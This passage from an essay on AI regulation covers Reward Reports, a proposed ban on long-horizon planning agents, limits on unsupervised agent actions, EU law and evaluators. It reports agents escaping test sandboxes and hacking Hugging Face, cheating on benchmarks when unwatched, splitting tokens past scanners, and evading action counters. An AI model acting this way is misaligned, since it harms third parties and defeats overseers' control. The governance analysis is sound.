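The proposed remedy is a document called a Reward Report, which *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) works out in detail. A Reward Report records why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it and what evidence would prove them wrong. The Model Cards that developers already publish, which are short documents on a model's intended uses and test results, omit this information, so a new card after every update would not be enough. The writers of a Reward Report also have to revise it as they learn how the released system behaves.

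*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the format with an imaginary deployment of Project Flow, a real simulator for training traffic controllers. In the example, Caltrans, California's transport department, runs a controller that advises self-driving cars near a freeway exit in Oakland when to speed up or slow down to smooth out stop-and-go traffic.

| Part of the report | What it records | Entry in the traffic example |
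|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates, contact | Trial on real roads from 1 January 2021 |
| Optimisation intent | Goal, rewarded measures, other measures to watch, known failures | Rewards steady speed and safe gaps; officials also watch vehicles per hour and congestion |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can object | Oakland and Berkeley can contest the results every six weeks |
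| Implementation | Reward formula, algorithm, data, retraining | γ = 0.999, steps of 0.2 seconds, retraining every six weeks |
| Evaluation | Tests and how well they predict real behaviour | Simulated freeway traffic, compared with conditions before the trial |
| Maintenance | Review dates, events that force a review, changelog | Any collision or near miss can reopen the report |

The reward at each step is

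25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead. The agent earns the full 25 points when traffic moves at 25 metres per second with gaps of at least one second. A crash ends the simulated run, so the agent loses all later reward. The formula leaves out which vehicles use the exit and what happens in nearby streets.

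The changelog records the effects of that omission. In February 2021, the system does worse on the road than in simulation, so the designers extend the simulated stretch of freeway from 500 to 800 metres. On 1 April, Caltrans reports that the controller is holding up diesel vehicles near the exit. Officials start monitoring diesel traffic separately but don't change the reward, because accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased. In May, they note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit and that diesel congestion there has dropped, and again they change nothing. In June, residents near the neighbouring city of Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles in their streets. The officials review the changelog and conclude that the controller has been causing these vehicles to avoid the exit.

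With steps of 0.2 seconds, γ = 0.999 gives an effective horizon of 200 seconds. The harm built up over weeks in streets outside the 800-metre stretch, so neither the reward nor the simulation could have captured it. The written record helped officials find the cause once people complained, but the complaints came ten weeks after the first warning, and the example ends with a taskforce and the controller still unrepaired. The story is invented, so it cannot be evidence that the format works. It also wrongly gives 1,800 steps for a one-hour simulation, which would have 18,000 steps at 0.2 seconds each. A real report would need a reader who checks such figures.

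There is little evidence that companies keep Reward Reports. The researchers opened a public collection and invited contributions, but apart from the traffic story, the paper's examples are reports they compiled themselves on existing systems. One covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve using people's ratings. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model or named any event that would trigger a review. Before release, paid testers had held conversations of only 15 messages. After release, users reacted positively to about 4% of the messages, so the ratings may reflect only the best and worst replies.

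A company has a reason not to write down which harms its reward leaves out, because a court or a competitor might later read the document. A language model that learns from many tasks, each with its own tests, has no single reward to describe, so a report on it would have to describe how the developers write and check the tests.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

Documentation rests on the assumption that people can run a system, see how it behaves and correct it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption for long-term planning agents. They define these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. The paper proposes barring developers from building any such agent capable enough to escape human control, and strictly controlling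 the resources needed to build one.

The case for the ban rests on the theory that a long-horizon agent has a strong incentive to secure its reward against people who might withhold it. Testing whether the agent would act on that incentive means giving it either a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which works only if the agent does not recognise it. An agent that knows it must pass a test before release has a reason to behave well during the test. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen said that a method for tricking agents could succeed for years, and lead to hundreds of papers, before failing on the first agents able to see through it. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could verify that an agent was safe.

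Events since then support both halves of the dilemma. DeBardeleben recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. The agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and, while looking for solutions to the benchmark, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test had caused the kind of harm it was supposed to measure. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits and had weakened its tendency to refuse, and DeBardeleben argues that the agent was still pursuing its assigned task. The break-in is evidence that tests can be dangerous, but not that the agent was acting to protect its reward. As for fake opportunities, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when a line of text identified its task as part of a benchmark.

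The argument is weaker as a reason to dismiss all testing. An agent that misbehaves in a test has shown that it is unsafe, and developers regularly catch models cheating this way. Only passed tests become less informative as agents get better at recognising tests. The design of the training can also provide evidence. Cohen has proposed an agent that talks to one person in a sealed room and maximises only its reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It would have no incentive to influence anything outside the room, so it would not be a long-term planner in the relevant sense. Cohen concedes that this isolation would be inconvenient for some uses. The incentive argument also assumes that a trained agent consistently pursues some long-term goal, which is still disputed for language models.

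A regulator would have to identify the forbidden agents by their horizon and capability, which are both hard to measure. The discount factor γ is a poor guide to the horizon because developers often set it to 1 for language models. Developers can also lengthen the horizon of agents trained only on short tasks by using a month of results to choose between versions. A legal definition would need to cover the length of training runs, the period over which developers compare versions, and any notes or memory that connect one run to the next.

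The proposal relies on proxies for capability. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that the only specific proxy the proposal suggests is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act uses the same measure and presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵, so a model that nobody would call a superhuman planner already exceeds that threshold. An agent could also stay below the threshold and gain planning ability by computing for longer in use, storing results for later, or continuing to learn after release. A threshold based on training computation could therefore ban harmless models and miss dangerous agents. Cohen accepts that there would be false positives.

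The proposed ban on agents that plan over long periods far better than people do would have been easier to put into practice in 2024. Cohen could then describe chatbots as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", that owed most of their ability to imitating human text. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents for long jobs, and companies depend on them. These agents may still fall short of the ban's threshold, because an agent can work for days without planning better than people do. But a ban that starts at the threshold works only if someone notices when a developer is about to cross it, and by the proposal's own reasoning, tests may not reveal this. A ban with a safety margin would rule out some of the agents that people already use. The EU AI Act regulates the largest models and bans certain practices, but it does not prohibit a model because of how far ahead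 it plans.

### Limits on the length of unsupervised runs

Osogami proposes regulating the number of actions an agent may take before a person has to step in, which is relatively easy to observe. The argument is that people design the list of actions available to an agent and can leave out the obviously dangerous ones, so any single action should be safe under normal conditions. A few actions in a row are not very different from one, but nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of actions are safe when an agent has optimised them together.

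The rule raises the limit on consecutive actions one step at a time. If there is enough evidence that every sequence of T−1 actions carries a very low risk of an irreversible global catastrophe, the rule treats sequences of T actions as similar enough to be low-risk too, and agents may take T actions in a row. Once experience shows that the risk at length T is also very low, the limit can rise to T+1. Osogami compares this to allowing models trained with 10²⁵ operations because those trained with 10²⁴ have proved safe.

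Developers would submit the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit, an explanation of how they count actions toward it, and the evidence that shorter runs are safe. The count could leave out steps with negligible outside effects, such as generating a token, and include those that affect other systems or people. An agent that controls physical devices would have a different limit from one that mostly writes documents. If several agents work together, their actions would count toward a combined total.

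The advantage over other safety rules is that a regulator does not have to define or observe dangerous states of the world. An agent's own actions are on record, while the state of an economy or a computer network is mostly hidden. But the step from T−1 to T can fail in several ways.

The most basic difficulty is that the safety of one sequence of actions may be no evidence that a slightly longer one is safe. A lock with a 30-digit combination, for example, stays closed through the first 29 correct digits and opens on the thirtieth. Long plans often have this form, with many harmless preparations and one step that uses them.

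The evidence is also much harder to collect than the rule suggests. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. That is too many to check, so testers can only run particular agents and see which sequences they produce. A newly trained agent may choose sequences that no earlier agent tried, even within the approved length. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a million ends badly, testers need about three million runs without a bad outcome, and then more runs at the next length. Larger increases in length would speed up the process, but the new runs would be less similar to those already tested.

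A limit on an agent's actions also depends on what counts as one action. An agent can write a program and run it with a single command, and the program may then do thousands of things that a limit on commands would not count. Similarly, a scanner failed to detect the access token that OpenAI's long-running model had split in two.

The most practical weakness arises when a run reaches the limit. Osogami's rule requires a sequence to be safe from any state that people would normally encounter without the agent, but after the first run the agent has already changed the state. If a person approves another T steps after a quick look, the second run starts where the first stopped, and the two approved runs can together do what the rule would forbid in a single run. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from the July break-in, which would have required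 about 352 approvals at a limit of 50 actions. A limit protects people only if the reviewer checks all the changes since the job began and has the time and authority to refuse.

Osogami acknowledges some of these gaps but offers no solution for agents that combine their efforts by chance. It is also unclear how to make an agent stop reliably at its limit. One suggestion is for the agent to count its own actions and shut down when it reaches the limit, but an agent that escapes its test environment may also escape its counter. Keeping the count in a separate system that controls the agent's access to tools would be safer. Osogami admits that the rule would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is intentional.

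### What European law requires

Current laws rely more on continuing review than on bans or fixed limits. In the EU, the Digital Services Act covers large platforms and the AI Act covers AI systems and models.

| Law | Duty related to long-run effects | Who has to comply | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from recommender systems; pay for a yearly independent audit | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | August 2023 for the first group |
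| AI Act | Do not use manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm | Anyone who supplies or uses such a system | February 2025 |
| AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| AI Act | Keep logs, monitor performance after release, control feedback loops | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | August 2026 in the original text |

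The duties in the last row are the most relevant to drift and the least settled. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers need to check the amended timetable before treating the original date as binding. The duties in the first three rows already apply.

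The Digital Services Act comes closest to judging a recommender by its long-run effects. Platforms must consider serious negative consequences for users' physical and mental well-being, and repeat the assessment at least once a year. They must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. But the Act does not prescribe a measurement, so platforms do not have to estimate how their policies change users' tastes, which Carroll and colleagues proposed, or compare a long-horizon recommender with a one-step one. An audit could therefore confirm that a company followed its procedures without measuring how many of its viewers are stuck.

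The AI Act uses the term "feedback loop" more narrowly than researchers do. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, providers have to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. This rule fits a hiring system that learns from its own past rejections, but it fits less well when a system changes the people its data describe, even though the data remain accurate. Social media recommenders and ordinary retail pricing programs are generally not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so this rule would not normally apply to them.

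The ban on manipulation applies more widely, and covers a technique's effect as well as its purpose. To use it against a recommender, an authority would still have to show that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique, and that this distorted people's decisions and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. That would be hard to show for a slow change produced by thousands of ordinary recommendations.

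### Auditing prices from a seller's records

Competition law in the EU and the United States mainly targets agreements between companies. If two pricing programs learn separately to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to find. Calvano and colleagues forced one of their simulated sellers to cut its price, which revealed that the sellers punished price cuts. An authority can rarely run that test in a real market.

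In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed an audit that needs only the data a pricing program collects. A statistical test takes the rounds in which a seller charged a certain price and checks whether another price would have earned it more in those rounds. The shortfall is called regret. A program that adapts well to market conditions should have little regret over time.

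The two invented sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price, and either could earn 16 for one round by undercutting the other. A seller that never undercuts therefore has a regret of 6 in every round and fails the audit. A seller at the competitive price passes because it could not have earned more by changing only its own price. The auditor does not need to know why the first seller kept its price high.

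A program also fails the test if it charges too much because it never learned that undercutting is profitable. The result is the same for customers, but a court may treat high prices maintained by a threat differently from those caused by a mistake. The auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge, so the program has to try different prices from time to time and record the results. The auditor also needs to know something about the seller's costs.

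Another objection is that the test counts only what a lower price would have earned in that round and ignores how rivals would have reacted later. It therefore requires sellers to price almost as if γ were zero. This is intended to rule out the threat of a price war as a reason for keeping prices high, but a shop may have harmless long-term reasons to forgo profit today, such as keeping prices steady for regular customers. A regulator could treat a failed test as grounds for an investigation and let the seller explain.

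### Published incidents and embedded evaluators

For language-model agents, much of the public evidence comes from the developers. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. These accounts are valuable because they describe whole sequences of actions that outsiders would otherwise never see. Readers can't use them to calculate how often the agents misbehave, because OpenAI did not publish the number of comparable runs that went well. The company also decides what counts as an incident and when to describe it. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of it until September.

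Legal duties to disclose leave large gaps. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds that companies don't have to disclose the vast majority of what they know about the automation of AI research, including their risk management and incidents, so they share it voluntarily and in a limited way, or not at all. The EU's duty to report serious incidents covers harm that has already occurred, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may not cover cases where an agent gets around a safeguard without causing such harm, although a reviewer would most want to see these near misses.

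Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

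An evaluator who stays for months can follow a model through training, internal use and release, and ask for records that a pre-release test would not produce. This arrangement also separates the people who check a system from those who benefit from releasing it. DeBardeleben recommends the same separation inside the software, so that the process that proposes an action is not the only one that approves and audits it. A company that monitors its agents with its own latest model does not fully meet that standard.

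Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, whereas the AI evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine. A handful of people cannot read millions of agent runs, so they have to rely on samples or monitors, which miss some failures and raise false alarms. It is too early to judge these arrangements by their results.

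### Who holds the records

Reviewing a trajectory requires a complete record of it, but different parties often hold different parts. A video company has years of viewing logs but does not know whether its viewers slept badly or later regretted the time they spent watching. A marketplace operator may see every seller's prices, while each seller knows its own costs. When a language-model agent works for a customer, the developer may have the model's reasoning and commands, but the effects are on the customer's computers or, as in the July break-in, on a stranger's.

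Tech Policy Press' *AI agents why we should strategize on governance* supports a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents IDs before they are deployed. An ID would let an investigator connect an agent's actions on one company's system with its actions on another. To reconstruct a change that took a year, the investigator would also need logs covering that year. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for a minimum of only six months, unless other laws set a different period.

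Records become more sensitive when they are kept longer and linked together. A year of viewing history can reveal when someone sleeps, falls ill or changes their political views, and removing their name does not hide a pattern unique to them. A coding agent's logs may contain a customer's source code, private messages and passwords. Investigators who use an ID to track an agent may also be able to track the person it works for.

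A company can reduce the risk to users by sharing aggregate figures, such as the share of viewers who are stuck each month. These figures roughly describe the state distribution and may be enough to detect drift. But the reviewer then depends on the company's definition of "stuck" and cannot see whether the same people are stuck all year or different people each month. The Digital Services Act instead lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms under conditions that protect users and trade secrets.

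Publication also carries risks. If a platform reveals its reward in detail, video makers can learn to exploit it. A full account of how an agent got around a safeguard may help an attacker, or end up in the training text of later models, as the paper on the vending-machine benchmark apparently did. Rival sellers might collude more easily if they could read each other's pricing records, so those records should go only to the authority. Embedded evaluators avoid some of these problems because they can examine sensitive records without taking them out of the company, but the public then cannot check their conclusions against the evidence.
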